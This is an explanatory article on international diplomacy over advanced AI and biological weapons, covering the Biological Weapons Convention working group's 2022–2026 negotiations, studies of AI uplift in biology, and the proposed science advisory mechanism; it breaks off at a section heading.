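# International diplomacy on advanced AI and biological weapons

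## The forums, their rules and the dangers they deal with

In international diplomacy on advanced AI and biological weapons, governments try to agree on rules for two technologies whose harms can cross borders. Most of it takes place at the United Nations and under treaties whose members meet in Geneva. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has been in force since 1975 and binds 189 states, is the oldest of these treaties and the only one devoted to biological weapons. Advanced AI has no comparable worldwide treaty. Governments discuss it in new UN bodies, in talks on autonomous weapons, and at summits that individual countries host outside the UN.

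Diplomats increasingly discuss AI and biological weapons in the same forums. On 7 December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres sent a video message to BWC members in Geneva, who have been negotiating since 2022 over ways to strengthen the treaty. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Chief Warns AI Boosting Biological Weapons Threat* (2026), Guterres said that "biological weapons could unleash a catastrophe from which the world never recovers" and that AI risked raising that threat sharply. Whether it does depends on how much AI can help someone who wants such a weapon.

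### What AI adds to the biological danger

Two kinds of AI model raise concerns about biological weapons. Some models learn from genetic sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text, and then propose new genes, proteins or whole genomes. The worry is that they could produce agents worse than those found in nature. General-purpose chatbots can coach a user through laboratory work that would otherwise take years of training, which could increase the number of people able to make an agent that already exists.

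The journal *Science* published the best-known result in biological design on 6 August 2026. A team led by Brian Hie of Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, had used two models, Evo 1 and Evo 2, to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria and not people, animals or plants. According to Xinhua's *AI used to design novel bacteriophage genomes in the lab* (2026), the researchers filtered thousands of candidates down to nearly 300 and built 285 of them, of which 16 yielded working viruses. Some of the 16 killed bacteria better than a well-studied natural virus did, and a mixture of them worked on bacteria that had become resistant to that virus. The hope is to treat infections that antibiotics no longer cure.

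Some of the commentary that month took the viruses for a new event. Lewis (2026), in *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, dated the first AI-designed viruses to August 2026. But the team had posted the same work as a preprint in September 2025, and Science News' *AI generated its first working genome* reported it then, down to the 16 working viruses. By the time of the journal article the result was almost eleven months old. The model was also openly available, and others had already adapted it to new tasks, as Pappas reported in *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. What could go wrong?*

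The experiment is some distance from a weapon. The team started from a small virus that biologists have studied for decades, and the designs stayed more than 90 percent similar to known bacteriophages. Arc Institute's *How We Built the First AI-Generated Genomes* (2025) adds that the developers deliberately left human viruses out of the training data. No rule obliges the next team to do the same, and nobody knows how well this safeguard works. Allison Berke of RAND, an American research organisation, told Pappas that the link between a model's training data and its abilities remains unclear, so a model might infer a dangerous sequence from more general data. As another safeguard, many suppliers of made-to-order DNA check what customers ask for, but they do so voluntarily. In 2025 Microsoft found that AI-generated sequences for toxic proteins could pass those checks, and quickly released software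 patches. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins University, writing alongside the *Science* article, called for a legal duty to screen.

The evidence on chatbots is mixed. In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models. But answering questions is very different from handling cells, and in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work. From June to August 2025 they gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks in an equipped laboratory and five tasks that together approximate work with viruses. Some participants, chosen at random, could use the leading AI models of the day with their safety filters off, while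 the rest had only the ordinary internet.

The models made no significant difference to how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), against five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. At 21 of 22 intermediate steps, a larger share of the people with AI succeeded. In a pooled analysis added afterwards, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

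The trial makes a very large effect from those particular models unlikely, but it does not prove that chatbots don't help. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 and 40 percent, but so few people finished that the trial had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Results differed for tasks done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as novices with only the internet, and did better than experts on three of the four test sets that allowed the comparison. The models alone often did better than the novices using them. The obstacle in the laboratory trial might therefore have been manual skill, which is hard to convey in text. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the trial's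 chat transcripts and found another cause, frequent wrong advice from the mid-2025 models. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice, so the trial tested models that have since been surpassed on one of the points where they failed. Manual skill is still an obstacle. AI companies' own records of attempted misuse are a separate kind of evidence that outsiders rarely see.

Lewis, who is sceptical of new agreements, argues for calm on different grounds. Lewis holds that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker, and that AI changes neither fact. The argument has some force for states with armies to protect, but less for a group that does not mind infecting itself. Lewis also overstates the historical support for it by counting only two small attacks. Japan used biological weapons in China before and during the Second World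 War, and letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001.

### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans, and what it lacks

Nearly everything useful in this field is dual use, meaning that it suits both peaceful and hostile purposes. A model that designs viruses against resistant bacteria is one example, and much older equipment is another. Lewis recalls that earlier efforts at control even considered restrictions on breweries, whose equipment can also produce biological agents. Judging a site from outside is just as awkward. In 1998 the United States bombed a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan after satellite images and a soil sample seemed to connect it with weapons. (Lewis gives this as a biological case, although the American suspicion concerned a chemical weapon.)

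The BWC deals with dual use by banning purposes rather than substances. Article I forbids states to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents and toxins of types or in quantities that peaceful purposes cannot justify, along with the means to deliver them for hostile use. A laboratory may therefore keep a dangerous microbe to make a vaccine but not to put in a bomb. Since the article covers agents whatever their origin or method of production, the ban already applies to a pathogen designed by an AI model. Article I does not explicitly ban use, but the Geneva Protocol of 1925 already prohibited use in war, and in 1996 the BWC's members confirmed that they regard any use as a violation of the convention.

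Other articles turn the ban into duties. Smith, Brockmann and Bromley (2026), in *Preventing Biological Weapons Proliferation*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, sort them by function:

- Article III forbids helping anyone else to acquire biological weapons, and states carry it out largely through export controls.
- Article IV requires each state to enforce the ban at home, for example through oversight of laboratories.
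- Article V commits states to consult one another when problems arise. The yearly reports known as confidence-building measures, on laboratories, outbreaks and national laws, grew up around it.
- Article X concerns the sharing of materials, equipment and knowledge for peaceful purposes, and matters most to developing countries.

The Brussels Times' *UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons* (2026) reports that Secretary-General Guterres named three gaps in the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC): it has no permanent body to assess science and technology, no dedicated mechanism for international cooperation, and no way to verify compliance. The lack of verification is the oldest complaint. The treaty banning chemical weapons has an organisation with its own inspectors, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. The BWC has only a small secretariat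 in Geneva, the Implementation Support Unit, which does not carry out inspections. The consequences became clear after the Cold War, when Russia admitted that the Soviet Union had kept up a large secret weapons programme for years after joining the treaty. States then spent most of the 1990s negotiating a system of declarations and visits, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001.

A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI of the Biological Weapons Convention. Russia did so in 2022, with allegations about laboratories in Ukraine, and proposed that the Council set up an investigation. Only China voted with Russia. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. Any of the five permanent members can veto such a proposal, including one to investigate itself.

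### Who does what

The BWC is directed at governments, while much of the concern about AI involves individuals and small groups. The main instrument for dealing with them is Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004. It obliges every UN member, whether or not it has joined the BWC, to withhold support from non-state actors who seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to outlaw such attempts, and to control the materials involved, including at the border. States report on their progress to a committee of the Council, but each one writes and enforces its own laws. Many states with biotechnology industries also follow the shared control lists of the Australia Group, an informal group of exporting countries.

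Diplomacy on AI is spread across more forums. The UN General Assembly has taken up civilian uses of AI and appointed a scientific panel of 40 experts. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as blinding lasers, discuss autonomous weapons. Governments have also met with the companies that build the most capable models at a series of summits that began at Bletchley Park, England, in 2023.

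| Forum | Who takes part | How it decides | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | One vote each; a simple majority, or two-thirds on important questions; often no vote at all | Recommendations to states |
| UN Security Council | 15 members, five of them permanent | Nine votes in favour and no veto | Can bind all UN members |
| BWC | 189 states parties | Consensus in practice | The treaty binds its parties; later understandings carry mainly political weight |
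| CCW | About 130 states parties | Consensus | The treaty and its protocols bind states that accept them; experts' reports do not |
| AI summits | Governments, companies and others whom the host invites | Each government decides whether to sign | Voluntary |

### How a text is made

A negotiation starts with a mandate, a short decision by a parent body that sets the subject, the deadline and often the decision rule. Delegations fight hard over mandates, because a group with a mandate to "consider" an issue cannot later insist on drafting a treaty. A chair, usually an ambassador, then listens to opening positions and circulates a draft. Because the draft is the chair's responsibility, governments don't have to defend it and can criticize it without insulting one another.

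Delegations do their substantive bargaining in informal consultations, which usually leave no public record. They propose wording and put disputed words in square brackets until someone finds a substitute. A group may agree on a paragraph *ad referendum*, that is, on condition that the whole document later passes. This allows progress on the easy parts, but a dispute over one chapter can then block chapters that are already finished. Finally, the text goes to the plenary, the formal session of all members, for adoption.

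Under consensus, the chair asks whether anyone objects and, if no one does, declares the text adopted. A delegation that dislikes the text can stay silent and put its reservations on the record afterwards. But one open objection blocks adoption, and delegations know this from the first day, so the threat of an objection shapes drafts long before the text comes up for adoption.

Supporters of a text blocked in one forum can sometimes get it adopted in another. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that worked by consensus, and within a week the General Assembly adopted it by a large majority. But outvoted states do not have to join. In 2017, 122 states voted for a treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, and no country that has nuclear weapons has joined it. A few countries host the leading developers of frontier AI, so rules adopted by a majority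 without those countries would achieve little. The need for their agreement is the best argument for consensus, and also the reason consensus gives them so much power over the result.

Binding treaties and voluntary commitments differ less than it seems. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) compared the exit terms of a range of treaties, including the BWC, and found that most set out how a single state may leave. A BWC member need only give three months' notice and explain which extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. Finke expects that great powers in an AI treaty without technical means of enforcement would comply mainly to protect their reputations, but a state that breaks a voluntary public commitment also risks its reputation. However, a treaty usually passes through a national parliament and into national law, which makes it harder for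 the next government to drop. Voluntary commitments are quicker to make and, unlike treaties, are open to companies.

Lewis would keep the companies and most governments out of the negotiations, arguing that every additional participant makes agreement harder. Lewis considers the UN the wrong place to begin because its membership is diffuse, but also argues that any AI agreement without China would have limited value. This reasoning is persuasive for limits on the most capable AI models, which only a few countries can build. It fits biology much less well, because laboratories that could misuse an AI model's help exist in most parts of the world, and a small negotiation would exclude the governments that would have to oversee them.

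## The Biological Weapons Convention working group, 2022–2026

Members of the BWC have spent four years negotiating over how to fill the gaps that Guterres listed. At the Ninth Review Conference in 2022, they created a working group, open to every member, to recommend ways of strengthening the convention. Its recommendations are meant for the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. Members hold these conferences about every five years to assess the treaty and make the main decisions about it.

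### The mandate and the first setback

The mandate, reproduced in the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), covers the convention "in all its aspects". Its seven topics are cooperation under Article X, new science and technology, confidence-building and transparency, compliance and verification, national implementation, assistance to a state facing a biological attack (Article VII), and the convention's organisation and finances. The 2022 conference also decided to develop two permanent bodies, called mechanisms, one to promote cooperation and the other to review science and advise the members. Neither could start until the working group had recommended a design.

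The group had 15 days a year for substantive talks, 60 in all, and the conference encouraged it to finish by the end of 2025 if possible. It works by consensus. Much of the public information about its meetings comes from Richard Guthrie, an independent observer who has reported on BWC meetings since 2006. CBW Events' *The Sixth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2025), a set of Guthrie's daily reports, describes how the first attempt to agree on a result failed.

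By 2024 many delegations wanted to adopt the two mechanisms early, at a Special Conference in 2025. Near the end of the December 2024 session, Russia blocked the plan by announcing an interpretation of the mandate that the plan's supporters did not share. Thirty-nine states, including the United States, put their own interpretation in writing, but this made no difference because a Special Conference would also have needed consensus. Delegations ended the session without trying to adopt the routine report of its proceedings.

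### From the rolling text to the colour system

Frederico Meyer, a Brazilian ambassador, had taken over as chair earlier in 2024. According to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Biological Weapons Convention Working Group on the Strengthening of the Convention*, he had also served in Geneva from 1998 to 2003, when the verification talks collapsed. In July 2025 he circulated a rolling text, a working draft that a chair keeps revising and that commits nobody. It drew on papers by the "Friends of the Chair", diplomats who had each worked on one topic. Meyer left out the two mechanisms and dealt with them separately.

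The longest part of the rolling text concerned verification. It proposed another working group, which would meet for 20 days a year to discuss possible forms of verification, but it did not propose inspections. The treaty's secretariat estimated that the meetings would cost about $600,000 a year. According to CBW Events, that is roughly 30 percent of the BWC's annual budget, which implies a budget of around $2 million. Estimates for the whole package ran to two or three times the current budget, still a very small sum for a global arms treaty.

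By December 2025 Meyer had turned the text into a draft report for the group to adopt. It had a mostly factual main part and three annexes, one with measures on the seven topics and one for each of the two mechanisms. Delegations went through the 29 pages paragraph by paragraph and "parked" whatever they could not settle. They had nearly finished page 9 by Wednesday evening and were starting page 21 when the session closed on Friday. At Canada's suggestion, Meyer began to drop any amendment that only one delegation supported. "Consensus here is not a veto – this is not the Security Council," he told the room. This reduced the number of parked paragraphs, but a single delegation could still block the report at the end.

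The draft's colour coding dates from this session. Green marks text that delegations have agreed in a formal meeting, yellow marks text they have agreed only in informal consultations, and the rest is uncoloured. About half the draft was green by the end of the week.

The members missed their 2025 target, so they added a session in February 2026, using days taken from the one planned for August. CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) describes one example of how members reached agreement, on four linked paragraphs about offers of help. Russia wanted to keep assistance after an attack (Article VII) separate from peaceful cooperation (Article X), while most others thought the two supported each other. States that had spent political effort on particular offers also wanted the text to list them. Meyer gave the paragraphs to a small group under Husham Ahmed of Pakistan,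 who returned with wording that favoured no particular initiative and left everyone, as he put it, "equally unhappy". The plenary accepted all four paragraphs as a package after a few minor edits.

The group took most of a week to settle four paragraphs. When Meyer closed the February session, it had used 50 of its 60 days, and he warned that what remained "may be the most difficult parts".

### The August 2026 session

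The group met again from 17 to 21 August. *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (CBW Events, 2026) covers the meeting day by day.

**Monday.** Meyer opened with the news of AI-designed viruses and told delegations that anyone who disliked a passage should offer "clear and concrete alternative wording". He set aside the role of consensus and the powers of the annual meeting, since he expected no quick agreement on either. He then tried to make quick progress by having the plenary turn yellow text green, which had gone fairly smoothly at earlier sessions. This time a delegation objected to the first yellow paragraph, and others objected to more. Meyer asked why they had sent people to informal consultations if they were going to reject the results. Most yellow paragraphs turned green, but a crowded small-group meeting on the rest achieved little. Meyer sent everyone home early to "think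 about if they want to be serious".

A diplomat who says yes in an informal meeting may still need approval from home. In February, the French delegation had held back on the four linked paragraphs because it was waiting for instructions from Paris. Some delegations may also have been saving concessions for the end. Many delegates told Guthrie that they had already given up a good deal and that it was now someone else's turn.

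By Tuesday, the green share had reached 90.6 percent. Meyer put sanctions on his list of postponed subjects and asked India to draft text on them. Delegates spent much of the day on the two mechanisms. They noticed that an English text from 2011 asked states to report "biannually", which can mean twice a year or every two years, and had to check the other five official languages, which all said every two years. They also reordered paragraphs so that the two mechanisms mirrored each other. Developing countries care most about cooperation and others care more about the science body, and neither mechanism is likely to pass without the other. On harder points, Meyer asked delegations with opposing views to draft together: Australia, Cuba and the Netherlands on export controls, and the United States and Canada on donors.

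On Wednesday, Meyer announced seven clusters of issues for parallel talks behind closed doors. Five met, on sanctions (led by India and Norway), confidence-building measures (Peru), verification (the Netherlands), the cooperation fund (Canada and South Africa) and science (Pakistan). The clusters saved time, but one-person delegations could not follow them all. The science cluster agreed that the new science body would report every year. In the sanctions cluster, the facilitator saw "a very slim and a very narrow landing zone".

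On Thursday, India presented its text on sanctions. The facilitators for verification and confidence-building measures still had nothing to present to the plenary, and the cooperation fund cluster did not meet.

On Friday, the plenary reached compromises on a paragraph about transfer restrictions, the whole section on confidence-building measures, and almost all the points that the future verification talks would cover. Iran and the United States both asked for more time on the same proposal. The fund remained unsettled. By the secretariat's count, 93.5 percent of the text was now green or yellow.

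### What the 93.5 percent counts

| Date | Share of the draft | Colours included |
|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | About half | Green |
| 9 February 2026 | About 60 percent | Green and yellow |
| 13 February 2026 | About 75 percent | Green and yellow |
| 18 August 2026 | 90.6 percent | Green |
| End of the August session | 93.5 percent | Green and yellow |

Agreement on 93.5 percent of the report's text is provisional. Delegations accept green paragraphs only *ad referendum*, so if the whole report fails, no state has to stand by any of its parts. Meyer used a more exact term in *Embaixador brasileiro diz que consenso global é crucial para salvar Convenção* (2026), an interview with the Russian state outlet Sputnik Brasil, calling 93 percent of the text "semi-approved".

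The percentage also counts a procedural sentence the same as a disputed one. The opening pages mostly repeat the mandate and record dates and office-holders, while the uncoloured remainder included the questions that Meyer had postponed because they were difficult. The figure can also rise without anyone changing position, because delegations sometimes drop passages they cannot agree on, a habit that Guthrie calls "consensus by deletion".

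Tuesday's count covers only green text, while the final count includes yellow. If the draft's length stayed about the same, the green share therefore grew by at most three percentage points during the last four days, despite the work in the clusters. Still, slow progress in August did not make failure in December certain. As CBW Events points out, negotiators make their final compromises only when little time remains, and some negotiations have succeeded that way while others have run out of time.

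### Access to biology against control of exports

The oldest dispute is over how much sharing Article X requires. It gives members a right to take part in "the fullest possible exchange". Many developing countries regard this right as what they were promised in return for giving up biological weapons and accepting controls on their laboratories. They see an exporting country's refusal to license laboratory equipment as a breach of that bargain. Some governments go further and argue that economic sanctions, which UN documents call unilateral coercive measures, are incompatible with Article X.

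Exporting countries reply that Article III forbids them to help anyone acquire biological weapons, and they insist on deciding for themselves what to sell and to whom. The treaty contains both duties and does not rank them. In practice, the two sides disagree over who may judge a refusal to sell. Importing countries want a way to challenge refusals, but exporters do not want to defend their decisions before other states, and sometimes could not do so without revealing intelligence.

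Iran, which is under extensive sanctions and has an obvious interest in the outcome, insists that the group treat all its topics equally. That would make it harder for others to set up the science body and leave Article X for later. India is well placed to mediate because it has belonged to the Australia Group of exporting countries since 2018 and also argues for developing countries' access to technology. India took most of the wording of its August draft from earlier Review Conferences and the Chemical Weapons Convention. Delegations still argued over whether to mention Article X by name and whether to write "peaceful uses" or "purposes not prohibited under the Convention".

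The paragraph the working group accepted on Friday repeats earlier conferences' language on transfer restrictions. Only one of its two sub-paragraphs was marked green to show agreement. Repeating old compromises may be the only way to get a text adopted, but it leaves importers with no way to challenge a refusal.

Delegations have had the same dispute over verification. In February the United States proposed that the future verification group cover only Articles I and II, which ban biological weapons and require states to destroy any they have. Many delegations objected. Some wanted the group to cover "all provisions of the Convention", which would include Article X and could allow it to review refusals to export as well as suspect laboratories. Others pointed out that other articles, such as Article III, also contain prohibitions. The compromise in August used language from Article I.

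Delegations also disagree over whether verification must be legally binding. China wants a binding protocol and said so again in a November 2025 policy paper, while the United States raised questions about the term "legally binding" in August. India asked that any arrangement apply equally to all members. The draft leaves these matters to the new group.

### Who pays for cooperation, and what they get for it

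The proposed cooperation mechanism would pay for projects such as training and laboratory partnerships, and most of the argument over it has been about money. It would not settle what rights members have under Article X. All members would belong to an Advisory Group, and a Steering Group of up to 20 states would run the programme.

At first the members disagreed over whether to fund it through voluntary contributions or assessed ones, which are compulsory shares of the treaty's budget. Assessed contributions are predictable and give every member a stake. But they would make poor countries pay towards their own assistance, and the members would have to set the budget by consensus, which tends to keep budgets small. Canada and Sweden had instructions to accept only a voluntary fund. South Africa said that its financial rules made voluntary contributions difficult but allowed assessed ones.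 Pakistan proposed "voluntary but assessed" contributions, with a suggested amount for each state, but others worried that states would treat the suggested amounts as maximums. The draft now provides for voluntary contributions. India reminded the August session that this had been a concession.

Donors also wanted recipients to pay part of each project's cost, so that they would maintain it after the foreign money stopped. Many recipients thought even a small share would prevent them from taking part. In February Meyer asked an Indian diplomat, Anmol Sher Singh Bedi, to work out wording, and the plenary adopted the resulting paragraph.

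Delegations found it harder to agree on outside donors. The European Union is not a party to the BWC, though its member states are, and the Netherlands said it would probably not contribute to the fund on its own if the EU could not. The United States objected to contributions from anyone but states parties, while every other delegation that spoke on the point wanted to allow other donors. According to CBW Events, the American delegation did not make its concerns clear, and its position seemed to reflect a change of policy in Washington.

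A proposal in February would also have given an observer seat in the Steering Group to any state that paid more than 10 percent of the annual target, or to any outside body that paid more than 20 percent. Critics thought this would let the rich buy influence, while supporters doubted that anyone would give much without some view of how the group spent the money. Russia objected separately because it opposes letting observers speak at BWC meetings at all. In August India suggested putting outside donors in the larger Advisory Group, which would include them while keeping the Steering Group small.

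Guthrie proposes judging the mechanism by whether it brings in money that would not have come anyway. Delegates seldom discussed this, and many amendments came from people who, in his judgement, had clearly never worked on a development project. The test is a good one, because a fund that relabels existing aid would give developing countries little reason to accept the rest of the package. The dispute over EU money suggests that members could still design a fund that attracts less money than it could.

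### Consensus and the annual meeting

The states that attend a Review Conference also hold a Meeting of States Parties every year. Some delegations want the annual meeting to be able to take decisions, especially about the new mechanisms. Otherwise, if a Review Conference cannot agree on some point, a mechanism might have to wait five years. As a precedent, the 2016 Review Conference failed to agree on a programme of work and passed the task to the 2017 annual meeting, which completed it. Opponents reply that only a Review Conference may decide. At the August 2025 session, a participant asked why the same states should be able to decide only once every five years.

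The annual meeting can now hardly discuss anything. The 2022 conference gave it three days a year, according to the BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025). But Russia has objected every year to the terms on which observers take part, and the meeting cannot adopt its rules of procedure without agreement on those terms. In December 2025 the chair, Clare Walsh of Australia, suspended the meeting for consultations that were meant to take 20 minutes and took 90. She then restricted the meeting to formalities, and it closed the same day. About a dozen delegations spoke, and none explicitly supported Russia. New powers for the annual meeting would therefore achieve little while one state can keep it from starting work.

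A related dispute is whether the new bodies should themselves decide by consensus. Supporters argue that cooperation between states rests on consent, and that a government that expects to be in the minority has good reason to want that protection. Opponents say the rule has become a veto. CBW Events notes that the few delegations that pressed hardest for consensus included those that had recently used it to block decisions.

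But the consensus rule has served other states as well. When the United States rejected the verification protocol in 2001, the rule stopped the talks even though some delegations wanted to continue. A state's view of the rule seems to depend a good deal on whether it expects to need it to block a decision.

### Confidence-building measures

These yearly reports are the only formal means of transparency under the BWC. The number of states that send them rose from 106 in 2023 to 113 in 2024 and at least 117 in 2025, the sixth record year in a row. About 70 members still send none. Bhutan, which attended the working group for the first time in 2025, said the main obstacle for small states was a lack of resources, not a lack of will. More detailed questions on the forms would make each report more useful, but because some states lack resources, fewer might answer them.

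Russia wants the forms to cover military biomedical work that one state carries out on another's territory, as well as plants that make animal vaccines. The first proposal would mainly affect the United States, whose armed forces run medical laboratories abroad, and it fits with Russia's 2022 allegations about laboratories in Ukraine. Requiring every state to report such work would be reasonable in itself, but few delegations can consider the proposal apart from those allegations. Meyer told Sputnik Brasil that such accusations between the United States and Russia had made dialogue harder than it was during the Cold War.

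Other states prefer voluntary steps, such as inviting foreign experts to review their work. Supporters see these steps as a way to test ideas that might later be used in verification, while opponents see them as a distraction from it. For months the two sides argued over whether the draft should list each other's proposals. In August Peru's facilitator found wording that balanced changes to the forms against voluntary measures, and the section was marked green. Delegations have yet to decide on the proposals themselves.

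### Which states are holding it up

CBW Events names Russia and Iran as the two delegations that had objected in recent sessions, while the great majority broadly supported the draft's direction. The two governments held a ministerial meeting a week before the August session and announced closer cooperation in several forums, including the BWC.

Iran has long objected to the substance, and used the consensus rule to weaken the results of the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences. In December 2025 it repeatedly proposed amendments that no one else supported. Russia relies more on procedure. It spoke more often at that session than any other delegation, and Guthrie could not tell whether it wanted to improve the text or use up the time. Some of its points were ordinary legal caution. For example, it wanted the report to separate obligations clearly from voluntary steps, but western European delegations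 thought the verb "encourage" already made the distinction clear.

Besides the two blockers, the United States also raised objections. It had supported the Special Conference in 2024, but in August 2026 it was the only state to oppose outside donors and the only one to reject wording on the geographical and gender balance of the scientific experts. It also asked to delete a reference to the Tianjin guidelines, a code of conduct for scientists that it had championed in 2022. China had first wanted the report to "endorse" the guidelines, then agreed to "acknowledge" but said it would accept nothing weaker. These disputes were smaller than the one over sanctions, but because the report required consensus, any of them could have stopped it.

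AI hardly features in these disputes. Delegates who discussed the text on science in 2025 preferred not to name particular technologies, so that the text would not go out of date. Khotcholava (2026), in *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention to address the biothreat spectrum*, a commentary for the UN's disarmament research institute, also argues for breadth, saying that biological threats now extend to agriculture and equipment as well as to risks from AI. Faster scientific progress has given delegations a reason to hurry, but it has not changed what importers want from exporters or Russia's view of observers.

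### The last session and the alternatives

Leonardo Bencini of Italy, who had presided over the 2022 conference that created the group, spoke on the final day of the August session, his last working day in Geneva. He was optimistic about December but warned that "if we don't find an agreement, the whole process risks imploding". The members would then be back where they were in 2021, he said, because nobody was going to repeat the exercise.

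Some delegates had begun to ask whether another forum would do better. CBW Events suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as the obvious candidate. The Protocol bans the use of biological weapons, so its members could take up the investigation of alleged attacks and the scientific advice investigators need. It has no equivalent of the Convention's Article X, so its members would not have to balance a science body against a cooperation fund.

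For developing countries, however, the protocol's lack of an equivalent to Article X is a reason to stay away. The protocol also does not ban making or keeping biological weapons, so a state could build up a stockpile without breaching it. Investigations would also be disputed. The UN Secretary-General can already investigate reported uses of chemical or biological weapons, but in October 2026 Russia and 17 other countries asked Guterres to review that arrangement, according to Sputnik's *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026). The move would avoid the dispute over Article X but not the one between Russia and the West.

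The working group opened its tenth and last session on 7 December 2026 with five days left to agree on a report. In a video message that morning, Guterres urged the delegations to reach consensus within the week so that the Review Conference could act "without delay". Hürriyet Daily News' *AI boosting biological weapons threat* adds that he asked states to give the new mechanisms enough people and money.

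Speed matters because the conferences are five years apart. Meyer told the August session that the group should look for ways to let the 2027 conference put its decisions into effect at once. If that conference only begins another process, members might have to wait until the next one, in 2032, before anything starts. The conference can also reopen any part of a report that the working group adopts, so a state that stays silent in December 2026 can still object in 2027.

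The annual meeting of 14–16 December 2026 is to set the dates of the Review Conference. The three previous annual meetings accomplished little beyond scheduling.

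## The proposed science advisory body for the Biological Weapons Convention

One of the two permanent bodies proposed in the BWC draft report would advise members on science. The treaty banning chemical weapons has had a similar advisory board since 1998.

### Why members want standing advice

Article XII of the BWC requires members to take new science into account at each Review Conference. The Evo models and the viruses designed with them appeared between the 2022 conference and the one due in 2027. The ban already covers such agents, but members also have to decide which equipment to control, which laboratories to supervise and what suspicious activity would look like. Those decisions depend on what is technically possible.

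The treaty's members have so far improvised their reviews of scientific developments. Governments and the secretariat write papers on new science before each Review Conference. Members also held two-day expert meetings in 2018, 2019 and 2021, which produced summaries by the chair instead of agreed findings. Since then the working group has heard technical briefings, and academies and research institutes have held lunchtime events. Nobody has the job of working out which developments matter most. Countries with large scientific services can do that themselves, but many others cannot. The International Science Council (2025), a worldwide federation of scientific organisations, therefore argued for a dedicated body that would inform every member, whatever its scientific resources. Pugwash's *The Biological and Toxin Weapons Convention* (2026), a briefing from a scientists' disarmament organisation,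 lists the capacity to review science, permanent institutions and verification as the three pillars of a stronger treaty.

### The design in the draft report

The BWC Working Group's draft of October 2025 contained a complete design for a Science and Technology Advisory Mechanism, and delegations changed parts of that design in February and August 2026. The mechanism would have two permanent parts and could add temporary groups.

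| Part | Members | Who chooses them | Meetings | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review Group | One expert from each state party that wants to take part | Each government names its own | Four days a year | Yearly report to members, and a five-year compilation for the Review Conference |
| Reporting Committee | Up to 25 | The Review Conference, from governments' nominees | Two meetings a year of three days each | Yearly findings and advice, passed on through the Review Group |
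| Temporary working groups | Up to 15, including outside experts | Their chair proposes names, and members can object | As needed, for a fixed period | A report on one topic |

All the experts would serve as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. Under the October draft, they would meet in closed session, supported by three new full-time posts in the secretariat. Member states' compulsory contributions would pay for the regular meetings and the committee members' costs. The mechanism could only advise, and each Review Conference would decide whether to renew it.

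Choosing the 25 is the delicate part. CBW Events' *Slow progress at the Eighth Session and some reflections on science advice* (2026) describes a two-step procedure that gained support in February. The chair of the mechanism would draw up a list from the governments' nominees, after consulting members, and the Review Conference would adopt it as a package, avoiding a separate fight over each name. But the first round needs a special arrangement, because the chair would have to start work before the conference that creates the post.

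Delegations have not settled whether committee members must already belong to the Review Group, though many want this. On 21 August the United States proposed adding the requirement to a paragraph on replacing members, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations. Russia answered that reserve candidates could come from outside the group. The United States withdrew its amendment but said it would have to review the related text. Under the agreed paragraph, the secretariat will announce any vacancy and members will meet informally, perhaps online, to pick someone from a reserve list. An earlier option would have let the government concerned send a replacement, but many delegations disliked it because it made the experts look like government representatives.

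The timing of the reports caused the most confusion. On 18 August the draft had the committee write a yearly report, followed by the words "for consideration by the review conference" in square brackets. Meyer asked whether he could remove the brackets, nobody objected, and the words became agreed text. The United Nations' *4th Meeting, 9th Session of the Working Group*, another automatic transcript, records that South Korea, France and Panama then explained that they had misunderstood what they were agreeing to, and that Britain apologised for not reacting in time. The British delegate objected that a body that "saves up five annual reports for a review conference" would give much less valuable advice. Russia replied that Article XII assigns the review of science to the Review Conference. That is a weak argument for delay, since the article obliges the conference to consider new science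 but does not stop members from reading about it earlier. Meyer concluded that the group had lost half an hour for nothing.

The next day a small group led by Pakistan worked out the compromise of yearly reports and a five-year compilation. The committee's work will go through the Review Group before it reaches members, as Iran had pressed for. In the October 2025 draft, the Review Group made a first survey and the committee then wrote findings and recommendations for the members. The Review Group is the larger body, and every government can have a nominee in it. If the group can also rewrite the committee's work, the committee will lose much of its independence. Germany also pointed out that if the committee meets after the Review Group, the group may have no chance to consider the committee's report before the Review Conference.

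### Why there are two bodies

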